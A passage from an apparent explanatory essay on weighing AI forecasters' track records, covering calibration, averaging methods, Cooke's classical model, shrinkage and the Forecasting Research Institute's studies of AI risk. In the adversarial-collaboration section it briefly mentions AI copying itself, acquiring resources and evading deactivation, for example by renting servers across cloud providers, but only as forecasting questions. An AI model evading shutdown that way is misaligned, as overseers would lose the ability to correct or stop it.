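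Carlini saw similar overconfidence on every question, among both people who expected AI to put everyone out of work and those who thought it would never be useful. Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, while one chose a range from $2 billion to $20 trillion. Some put AI in the bottom half of contestants even at the top of their range, although Carlini thinks a model available when he launched the survey could probably have beaten half the field in some contests.

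AI Digest's respondents did much better on their five AI tests, where 81% of their 80% ranges contained the outcome. They were different people answering different questions, and they were looking only one year ahead, while Carlini's readers had to look at least two. Overconfident people tend to finish near the top or bottom of a ranking, because their bold answers are either very right or very wrong. A planner can run Carlini's check on a group of advisers before relying on any of them. If no single answer lies inside more than half of their 90% ranges, at least half of those ranges will miss the outcome.

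### A checklist for auditing a record

1. Ask for a complete list of predictions. The State of AI Report has a page of its best predictions, State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*, as well as a full scorecard, and only the full scorecard can show a hit rate. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what the person predicted. An auditor would look at every occasion on which someone gave a crash an 80% chance, including those when no crash followed.
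2. Check the dates. Find out when the person made each prediction, what was already public by then, and whether it had a deadline.
3. Look for probabilities. One forecast in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents. Readers can check whether this happens, but they can't calculate a Brier score, because the forecast has no probability.
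4. Find an independent grader, ideally one who uses rules fixed in advance. If the forecasters graded themselves, count every partial hit as a miss and see how much the result changes.
5. Compare the record with what others expected at the time. The best comparison is with people who answered the same questions on the same dates. If there were none, use a "no change" forecast and a simple trend line.

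## How much weight a good record deserves

Suppose three advisers estimate the chance that, by the end of next year, AI will be able to carry out a major cyberattack without human help. They say 5%, 20% and 60%. The planner has audited their records and found the third adviser's to be the best, but still has to choose one probability for the roadmap. The planner could adopt the third adviser's 60%, average all three estimates, or give the third adviser extra weight in the average. With a larger group, the planner could also average only the few people with the best records.

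The plain average is 28%. Another method is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The natural logarithms of the three advisers' odds are −2.94, −1.39 and 0.41. They average −1.31, which converts back to a probability of 21%. Doubling the third adviser's weight raises the plain average to 36% and the log-odds average to 29%. The choice of averaging method changes the result here about as much as counting one person twice.

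Averaging log-odds gives more influence to people who are nearly certain. If the first adviser said 0.1% instead of 5%, the plain average would fall only from 28% to 27%, but the log-odds average would fall from 21% to 7%. The larger drop makes sense if the adviser has a decisive reason for being so sure. But if the adviser is overconfident, one person's error has almost cancelled two warnings, so the plain average is the safer default for grave risks.

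Averaging the endpoints of advisers' date ranges can produce a range that nobody believes. If one adviser is 90% sure that a capability will arrive between 2027 and 2029 and another is 90% sure of 2037 to 2039, the averaged range is 2032 to 2034. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that a standard statistical test rejected ranges averaged this way as badly calibrated in 18 of 33 studies of expert judgement. Averaging the probabilities the advisers give to each year avoids the problem. In this example, it leaves about a 45% chance on each of the two original periods.

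### The best forecaster or the whole crowd

The most accurate forecaster in one period is often a poor guide to the next. The economist Sung Won Sohn credited his winning inflation forecast to a visit to a jeans maker. In the following half-year, he ranked 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation among roughly 50 economists. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, use his case to introduce a comparison of three strategies: following the best person, averaging everyone, and averaging a small group with the best records.

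They tested the strategies on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies, of things like temperatures and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts of the American economy that professionals made between 1969 and 2009. The table shows how much smaller each strategy's error was than the average individual's. The small groups had two to ten members.

| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
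|---|---|---|
| Average everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Follow the person who did best last time | 12% | 15% |
| Follow the person with the best record so far | 25% | 10% |
| Average a small group that did best last time | 34% | 26% |
| Average a small group with the best records so far | 42% | 24% |

Following one person was the worst strategy in both datasets. Small groups did about as well as the whole crowd or slightly better. To beat the full panel of economists, the researchers needed just the three who had done best last time, but they needed six when they chose by longer records.

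Averaging works when people's errors fall on both sides of the truth. If one adviser expects a capability in 2028, another expects it in 2034 and it arrives in 2030, they are wrong by two and four years, but their average, 2031, is wrong by only one. If they instead expect 2032 and 2034, both are late and their average is wrong by three years, the same as their average error. Many people overlook that errors can cancel out. Mannes and colleagues described a committee whose five members each forecast cinema attendance, with average errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people respectively. Of 96 adults, 67 thought that the committee's average forecast would be wrong by 30, the mean of the members' errors.

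This mistake leads people to rely on too few advisers. In another experiment, 80 students earned money by choosing whose interest-rate forecasts to use from a panel of 11 economists, over 24 rounds. Those who could pick either one economist or the whole panel's average picked one economist 80% of the time. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by averaging the panel in every round. Many students who were allowed to combine a few economists chose two, but the best policy was to average the top six.

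The first few people a planner adds bring most of the benefit. The researcher Jack Soll asks his students to guess how many dollars' worth of nickels fit in a water bottle. According to the Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, a single guess is off by an average of $45, the mean of two guesses by $35 and the mean of three by $30. Going from one person to two helps as much as going from 10 to 50. Soll recommends choosing a small group by track record mainly when there are 30 or more people to choose from.

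A small group is also useful only if its members can be identified in advance. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri note in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* that the whole crowd is hard to beat where chance plays a large part, such as in picking shares.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists keep finding that plain averages of forecasts beat sophisticated weighted ones, although a planner should in principle do better by giving each adviser exactly as much weight as they deserve. They call this the forecast combination puzzle. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes it to error in estimating the weights from a limited number of past results. *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) examines the other half of the explanation, that estimation error can only matter this much if perfect weights would bring little gain.

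Suppose a planner consults two advisers whose errors are independent, and the average squared error is 1.0 for the better adviser and 1.5 for the other. The ideal weights, inversely proportional to those errors, are 60% and 40%, which give a combined squared error of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, only about 4% more. If the planner overrates the better adviser and uses 70% and 30%, the error is also 0.625, and giving the better adviser more than 70% is worse than using equal weights. Few records are long enough to show whether 60% or 70% is right.

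The calculation changes if the advisers are very unequal. If two advisers have squared errors of 1 and 9, the ideal weights are 90% and 10%, which give a combined squared error of 0.9, while equal weights give 2.5. Equal weights are therefore a good rule for people of similar ability but a bad one for a panel that includes somebody who is regularly far off.

### Cooke's classical model

In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert on a panel typically had a calibration score hundreds of thousands of times the worst expert's. Roger Cooke developed a six-step method for weighting experts, the classical model, which analysts have used on volcanic eruptions, food poisoning and invasive fish.

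1. The analyst writes *seed questions*, usually about ten, from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them.
2. Each expert answers with a range and a middle value. For example, an expert might be 90% sure that a figure is between 20 and 80, and think it equally likely to be above or below 45.
3. The analyst calculates a calibration score, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.
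4. The analyst calculates an information score, which is higher for experts who concentrate their probability on a narrow range.
5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, but gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that makes the combined forecast score best on the seed questions.
6. The analyst uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions that actually matter.

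As a simplified example, suppose calibration depends only on how often the truth falls outside an expert's 90% ranges. Anna misses on two of ten seed questions and Ben on four. A perfectly calibrated expert would have at least two misses 26% of the time and at least four only 1.3% of the time, so their calibration scores are 0.26 and 0.013. Ben gives much narrower ranges, so his information score is 1.5 and Anna's is 0.5. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.13 for Anna and 0.02 for Ben, so Anna gets 87% of the weight. With a calibration cut-off of 0.05, Ben gets none. Because the scores are multiplied, an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

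Colson and Cooke found in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate on the calibration test.

The main questions in these studies rarely get answered, so researchers test the model on the seed questions. Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that strong would occur about one time in a thousand. With performance weights, the typical combined score was 1.44 times the equal-weight score on the other 20% and 3.36 times on the questions used to set the weights, so most of the apparent advantage disappeared on new questions.

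The remaining advantage came from narrower ranges. The performance-weighted forecasts had about twice the information score of the equal-weighted ones, but only about 75% of their calibration score. So a planner who mainly needs a date range that reliably contains the truth might still prefer equal weights.

Critics have found weaker results. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later extended this test to 40 studies and found no significant difference.

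Cooke replied that the test is unfair to performance weights, using the example of a coin. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. Ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, so the experts get equal weight and their combined forecast for tails is 50%. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses favour the expert who expected heads, who now gets four times the other's weight. The combined forecast then gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing any toss lowers the forecast for its result in the same way, so the test makes the weights look worse than they are. Cooke is defending his own method, but his arithmetic is sound.

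Another criticism is that weights based on seed questions tend to favour a few individuals too heavily. In 12 of the 33 studies, the most widely used version of the model produced the same forecast as the best single expert, so the rest of the panel had no influence. Relying on one expert is risky if the seed questions differ from the real one. Seed questions about AI are easy to write because new test scores come out every month, but an expert who predicts those scores well may know little about when a government will regulate AI. A planner who wants to use the model to forecast regulation needs seed questions about past bills and rulings.

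### Weighting people by what they add

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measure how much each person improves the group's forecasts. They score the group's average forecast with and without that person, and average the difference over all the questions the person answered. They weight people who improve the group's score in proportion to the improvement, and give no weight to people who make it worse.

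Suppose the cyberattack in the example happens. The three advisers' average forecast of 28% then has a Brier score of 0.51. Without the third adviser, the average would have been 12.5% and the score 0.77, so including the third adviser improved the score by about 0.25. Without the first adviser, the average would have been 40% and the score 0.36, so including the first adviser worsened the score by about 0.15.

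Budescu and Chen tested the method on a forecasting website where 1,233 volunteers had made predictions about 104 current events. They assigned weights only to the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions. Weighting by contribution removed about 28% of the gap between the plain average's score and a perfect one. An unweighted average of only the people who improved the group's forecasts removed 17%, so more than half of the gain came from leaving out those who made the forecasts worse. Weighting people by their own past scores instead made the gap 39% larger.

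Ordinary scores did so badly because most people made similar forecasts. Nearly everyone scores well on an easy question and badly on a surprising one, so the scores hardly separate them. Contribution rewards people for being right when most of the group is wrong. The method also beat the plain average on 71 of 90 new events, and Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied it to a multi-year geopolitical forecasting tournament.

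Weighting forecasters by their contribution did not work everywhere. On the new questions about the economy, it did about 10% worse than the plain average. Budescu and Chen also tried the method on professional forecasts for the European Central Bank. For inflation, a plain average of the six top contributors did best, and groups of one or two did worse than the whole panel. For economic growth, neither the plain average nor the weighted one beat giving every outcome the same probability. Only 27% of the forecasters improved the group on both, while 41% improved it on one and harmed it on the other. These economists study both figures every quarter, and their records still often didn't transfer between them, so a planner shouldn't assume that a good record on test scores transfers to employment.

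Another weakness of contribution weights is that, while AI keeps beating expectations, they favour anyone who always predicts faster progress. Those forecasters' weight would therefore be highest just when progress slowed.

### How much of an advantage to believe

Part of any good record is luck, so a planner should expect a smaller advantage in future than the record shows. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, and a simple version is:

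Expected future advantage = observed advantage × n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of resolved questions, and k is the number at which the planner should believe half of what the record shows. The value of k is the variance due to luck on a single question divided by the variance in true skill between people. If true differences in Brier score are typically about 0.02 and luck typically changes the difference on one question by about 0.155, k is (0.155/0.02)², or about 60.

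Suppose the third adviser's Brier score has been 0.04 better than the others' over 20 questions. If k is 60, the expected future advantage is 0.04 × 20/(20 + 60), or 0.01.

To turn this advantage into a weight, we first set aside the part of the Brier score that comes from chance, which even the best possible forecast can't remove. The rest is the squared distance between a person's probability and that forecast. Suppose the first two advisers are typically 20 percentage points away from it, which adds 0.2², or 0.04, to their scores. The third adviser's advantage lowers the expected addition to 0.03. If the advisers' errors are independent, their weights should be inversely proportional to these amounts, so the third adviser gets four-thirds of the weight of each of the others.

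The table shows how the length of the third adviser's record changes the plain average if the observed advantage is always 0.04.

| Third adviser's record | Expected future advantage | Weight compared with each of the others | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 28% |
| 20 independent questions | 0.01 | 1.33 | 31.5% |
| 300 independent questions | 0.033 | 6 | 48% |

A planner who took the observed 0.04 at face value would conclude that the third adviser's forecasts were perfect, and would put 60% on the roadmap. A 20-question record justifies moving the figure by about three points. It justifies even less if all the questions were about AI progress, since 20 questions that correlate at 0.3 count as only about three independent ones. The combined forecast would then be 29%. A record of several hundred varied questions deserves much more weight, but few people who forecast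 AI have one.

### Several people from one circle

Suppose the third adviser recommends two colleagues, who also say 60%. The plain average of all five estimates is 41%, up from 28%. If the three colleagues use the same data and learned the same arguments from one another, the planner has almost no new evidence for that increase. It is better to average their estimates first and count the result as one opinion, which brings the overall figure back to 28%.

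When forecasts are averaged, independent errors can matter more than individual skill. Suppose three colleagues are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points, and their errors correlate at 0.8. Their average is still typically wrong by about 9 points. If three less skilled people are each typically wrong by 14 points, but for unrelated reasons, their average is typically wrong by about 8.

People in the same circle rarely have identical views, though. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was more than two years earlier than his colleague Eli Lifland's. When colleagues disagree this much, a planner can reasonably give their circle somewhat more weight than one person. Signs of a circle include a shared employer, a shared dataset, a shared model of how AI will progress, or the same few people in everyone's acknowledgements.

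Planners may find it hard to value advisers who disagree. In research that the Fuqua School of Business describes, Soll and two colleagues asked people to imagine hiring four consultants to predict a company's value. People who saw only the consultants' backgrounds preferred a varied group, but those who saw only the predictions were more willing to trust consultants who gave similar answers, and these consultants usually had the same expertise. Planners can guard against this by choosing advisers before seeing their forecasts.

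### Correcting a known bias

A weighted average of forecasts always falls within the advisers' range. If three advisers expect a capability in 2032, 2034 and 2036, every weighted average is 2032 or later, even if all three dates are known to be too late. When a whole group is wrong in the same direction, the planner has to correct the forecasts rather than reweight them.

Bright Line Watch surveys political scientists about American democracy. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked these experts' predictions for 69 harmful events, such as deadly violence over an election result. On average the experts gave these events a 45% chance, but only 22% of them happened. When an expert gave an event a 40–50% chance, it happened less than a quarter of the time, and when an expert gave it more than a 90% chance, it happened 61% of the time.

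Little corrected the forecasts by fitting a curve that relates the probabilities experts gave to how often the events happened, then replacing each new forecast with the matching value on the curve. In the November 2024 survey, this lowered the experts' median forecast that President Trump would create a board to review generals from 70% to 41%, and the forecast that the Senate would remove its parliamentarian by June 2025 from 50% to 14%. The highest forecasts hardly changed, because 13 of the 16 events with a median forecast above 75% had happened.

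| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Individual experts, corrected | 0.14 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 |
| Median of the experts, corrected | 0.10 |

The correction helped more than taking the median did, and the two together halved the error. The correction would probably help less with new events, because Little fitted the curve to the same 69 events used to score it. Many of those events also shared causes, so they provide less evidence than 69 unrelated ones would.

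Bright Line Watch still uses this kind of correction. In July 2026 it asked experts whether two or more losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede that year. Its report *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) gives the corrected forecast as 14%, close to the 17% from Metaculus, while three AI systems gave between 26% and 42%. The experts also put the chance that such a candidate would overturn the result at 27%. That was probably too high as well, but Bright Line Watch did not correct it because it had no past forecasts of that type to fit a curve to.

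### Whether to correct forecasts of AI progress

The people policymakers consult about AI have often underestimated its progress. In the second half of 2025, for example, the best FrontierMath score rose 1.8 times as much as the expert panel had forecast. A planner could therefore multiply the panel's next forecast of this kind by 1.8, turning an expected rise of 10 points into 18.

A correction that large needs much more evidence than the panel has produced so far. Bright Line Watch based its correction on 69 resolved events. The panel has few results on AI's abilities, and they all depend heavily on the same pace of progress. Underestimates can also be spotted sooner than overestimates, so the fairest test uses only forecasts whose deadlines have passed. The panel's 2026 forecasts for difficult programming problems and time horizons resolve at the end of December, and both already look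 too low.

Forecasters may also have corrected themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute found in its spring 2026 survey that superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI, so a correction based on their 2022 forecasts would add progress they have since allowed for. But the panel's time-horizon forecast came from the same survey, so the experts and superforecasters had probably not adjusted enough by then.

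Whether forecasters overestimate or underestimate progress also depends on the forecaster and the subject. AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath but expected too much progress in software repair. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, and both groups in the 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about climate technology. Multiplying everyone's forecasts by the same factor would make some of the best ones worse.

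Broad expert panels' short-term forecasts of AI's abilities deserve a modest upward correction. Following the logic of shrinkage, a planner might correct for half of the observed error for now, multiplying the panel's expected gains by 1.4 instead of 1.8. The planner should recalculate the factor as more forecasts come due, and drop it once the errors start to go in both directions. There is no similar case for raising forecasts of public concern about AI, which were already too high, or of new laws, where there are too few results to measure a bias.

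A planner who uses both weights and corrections can also count the same evidence twice. Giving extra weight to advisers because they expected fast progress already uses the panel's misses to raise the combined forecast, and multiplying the result by 1.4 would use them again. The planner can give more weight to any advisers who avoided the error and leave the forecasts alone, but if nobody avoided it, only a correction will help.

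## Whether short-run accuracy carries over to long-run risks

To correct a group's forecasts, a planner needs past forecasts of the same kind with known outcomes. None exist for the gravest risks on a roadmap, such as AI causing human extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) consider forecasting tournaments a poor fit for such risks because forecasters wait too long to learn how accurate they were, and earlier events that could stand in for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

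Most evidence about forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one large set of Good Judgment's data, the average question stayed open for 214 days, and 2100 is more than a hundred times as far away. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) cites a study in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead still beat simple base rates on some types of question, though they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead. Skill therefore declines over longer periods but doesn't necessarily disappear, and nobody has measured how much remains after 75 years.

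### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The 2022 tournament asked the same people about the next few years and about the rest of the century. The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of AI-caused extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The people with the best short-run scores did not mostly side with either group, so those scores don't give a planner a reason to favor one group's estimates.

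The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence about AI in particular. The institute's summary names only four AI results among the 38, and many of the other questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Someone who badly underestimated AI could still score well overall by being right about other subjects, such as hydrogen prices. The specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters on the four AI results, so a score based only on AI might have correlated with beliefs about AI risk even though the overall score did not.

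Luck also makes a real correlation harder to detect. Suppose skill correlates with risk estimates at 0.3, but luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in accuracy scores. The measured correlation would then be about 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. A study with 169 participants would have only about an even chance of finding this statistically significant.

A correlation near zero means only that this test can't show which group, if either, is more reliable about 2100. One group may still be reasoning much better than the other.

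More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and they will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long run. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

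After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why the two groups disagreed so much about AI. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find evidence that would change their minds. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the tournament. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended many of them.

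The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. They read each other's arguments, debated online and held one-to-one video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The estimates changed little over two months of this. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited growing attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well, since each side could summarise the other's arguments accurately.

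The sides also largely agreed on how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be very hard. The concerned group reasoned from the history of more intelligent species driving others extinct.

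The size of the gap depends heavily on the event. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the two groups' final medians differ by a factor of about 170. For any of several bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe drop in well-being, the medians by 2100 were 35% and 7.6%, a factor of less than five. Over the next thousand years they were 40% and 30%. The gap may not matter for some preparations. One sceptic argued that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

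### The search for a question that would settle it

The collaboration's main task was to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. They then spent about an hour each on four refined questions.

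For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would estimate the long-run risk to be if it happened. The organisers could then calculate what each person's estimate should be if it didn't happen, because the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average to the person's current estimate. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. If it doesn't, her estimate should fall to (20% − 0.35 × 28%)/0.65, or 15.7%.

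The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled setting. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this question was expected to reduce disagreement more than any other. The table shows the pair in the middle of the ranking, under the study's aliases.

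| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if METR doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If METR finds these abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They will disagree less only if METR doesn't find them. Combining their forecasts gives about a 22% chance of a positive finding, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure of disagreement, by which the expected reduction is 5.35%.

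This figure is low partly because seventy years remain after 2030, and much of what will decide the outcome may happen then. A sceptic also can't consistently expect to change their mind by much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, can't see more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because that alone would put their current estimate above 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that if one question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

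People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether avoiding deactivation meant an AI renting servers from several cloud companies, so that a copy always survives, or breaking into secure computing centres, which is far harder. If a sceptic pictures the rented servers and a concerned participant pictures the break-in, they will react differently to the same finding.

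Participants could still change their minds a lot despite an expected reduction of 5%. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the three abilities, but gave this only a 1% chance. The median concerned participant would lower theirs from 25% to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about preventing misalignment agreed on a solution in principle by 2030, and gave this a 5% chance. The study also didn't measure how views would change if several surprising events happened together.

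Many of the developments that fill the news would hardly change the participants' estimates of catastrophic risk. The median participant on each side would not change their estimate if American economic growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required tests of AI systems before release. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure, but said that success would raise their risk estimate only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Forecasters who foresaw AI's recent proofs have shown that they understand its progress in mathematics, but on the participants' own account such proofs are very weak evidence about catastrophe.

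### More informative questions

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) looked for AI questions that might reveal more about long-run risk than popular ones do. It drew on interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. They then named events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would substantially change this estimate, and further events that would matter if the earlier ones occurred. The result is a branching diagram called a conditional tree.

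The researchers wrote 75 forecasting questions from these interviews. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their view of the risk. The researchers compared 13 of the questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

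One of the best 2030 questions asked whether AI systems would take away basic rights from many people, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. On average, the superforecasters would learn 3.55% as much from its answer as from knowing for certain whether AI causes extinction. The figure for the most informative platform question was 0.28%.

Even 3.55% is small, so the method improves the questions but doesn't solve the problem. It was also expensive, and eight people are too few for firm conclusions about which questions are best. All the participants were either experts worried about AI or fairly sceptical superforecasters, so the study can't separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of their views on risk.

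The comparison shows a gap in existing track records. The speed of AI progress accounted for 48% of the topics on the platforms and 36% of those from the interviews, while harm from AI accounted for 7% and 20%. A forecaster with an excellent record on popular AI questions has therefore had few chances to show judgement about the events that both superforecasters and experts consider most relevant to the long-run risk.

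### Agreement about acceleration, disagreement about its effects

In a pilot survey after the release of GPT-5, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about two steps in the argument about AI risk: first whether AI could greatly speed up its own development, and then what such an acceleration would do to society. The respondents were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters.

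The survey measured progress by *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If a developer doubles its computing power and also finds algorithms that need half as much, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
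|---|---|---|
| Chance of a threefold acceleration | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Chance of each extreme social event | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

Learning that AI could do month-long research would shrink the gap on acceleration from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters would raise their estimates. This can't be compared directly with the 5% in the adversarial collaboration, which averages over both possible answers. The two groups may therefore come to agree about the speed of AI progress within a few years.

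The extreme events included world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. Both groups thought these events more likely if AI progress accelerated threefold or tenfold, but their forecasts remained far apart. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The superforecasters were split on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such rapid change.

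The survey had 18 respondents, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so a larger survey could easily produce different medians. The experts had all forecast AI trends before, so they don't represent AI researchers in general. But the pattern matches that of the adversarial collaboration, where the two sides agreed that powerful AI was coming and disagreed about its consequences. Checking how well someone has predicted AI progress therefore tests them on the part of the argument where people are already coming to agree.

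### Questions that a panel's opinion will settle

Researchers who need an answer before 2100 sometimes ask forecasters to predict what a person or panel will say at an earlier date, as in the question about Nick Bostrom. In the adversarial collaboration, the most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by then.

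Questions about what a future panel will estimate have definite answers, so researchers can score the forecasts and pay people for accuracy. The panel's estimate in 2030 may also reflect developments that today's question-writers haven't imagined. But a correct forecast shows only that someone predicted the panel's opinion. If superforecasters still put the risk at 0.4% in 2030, a person who expected this will score well even if the panel is badly wrong.

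Each side also trusts its own people most. The median sceptic would not change their estimate if the alignment researchers became less worried, and the concerned group expects to become slightly more worried if the researchers don't change their minds. The researchers' answers would therefore probably widen the gap between the two sides' estimates.

These questions are easy to misread, as a dispute over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows. The average expert predicted that in 2030, 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

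Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 17% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 17%, or about 23%. Another expert who sees a 25% chance of rapid progress, and expects shares of 80% and 4%, would also answer 23%.

Some respondents probably answered a different question from the one asked, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so. The institute corrected its wording, so the report now describes the 23% as a predicted share of the panel. The institute defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. It also pointed out that its main findings were based on many other questions.

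Both sides had a point, since a forecast of the panel's vote is easy to score, but a planner mostly wants to know how likely rapid progress is. One critic suggested asking for both, which would let the institute reward accuracy and learn what experts believe. Until the institute does that, a planner shouldn't enter 23% on a roadmap as the probability of rapid progress. A planner should also be careful with the 28% for "slow", because even that scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some modern homes.

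### What past misses say about a low estimate

There is a good case for giving forecasting records very little weight on long-run risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. If a die has a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6. Someone who is excellent at predicting ordinary dice has no special knowledge of the hidden sides. CSET suggests reporting both ends of such a range. A planner would still have to decide how much to spend on preparations, but could see how much uncertainty remains even when a forecaster has a good record.

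Even so, some low estimates of long-run risk depend on beliefs that recent events have tested. Several sceptics in the adversarial collaboration argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to cause extinction, or that society would have time to respond to early signs of danger. Both arguments are weaker if AI improves faster than the sceptics expect. Superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to trust this part of their reasoning less.

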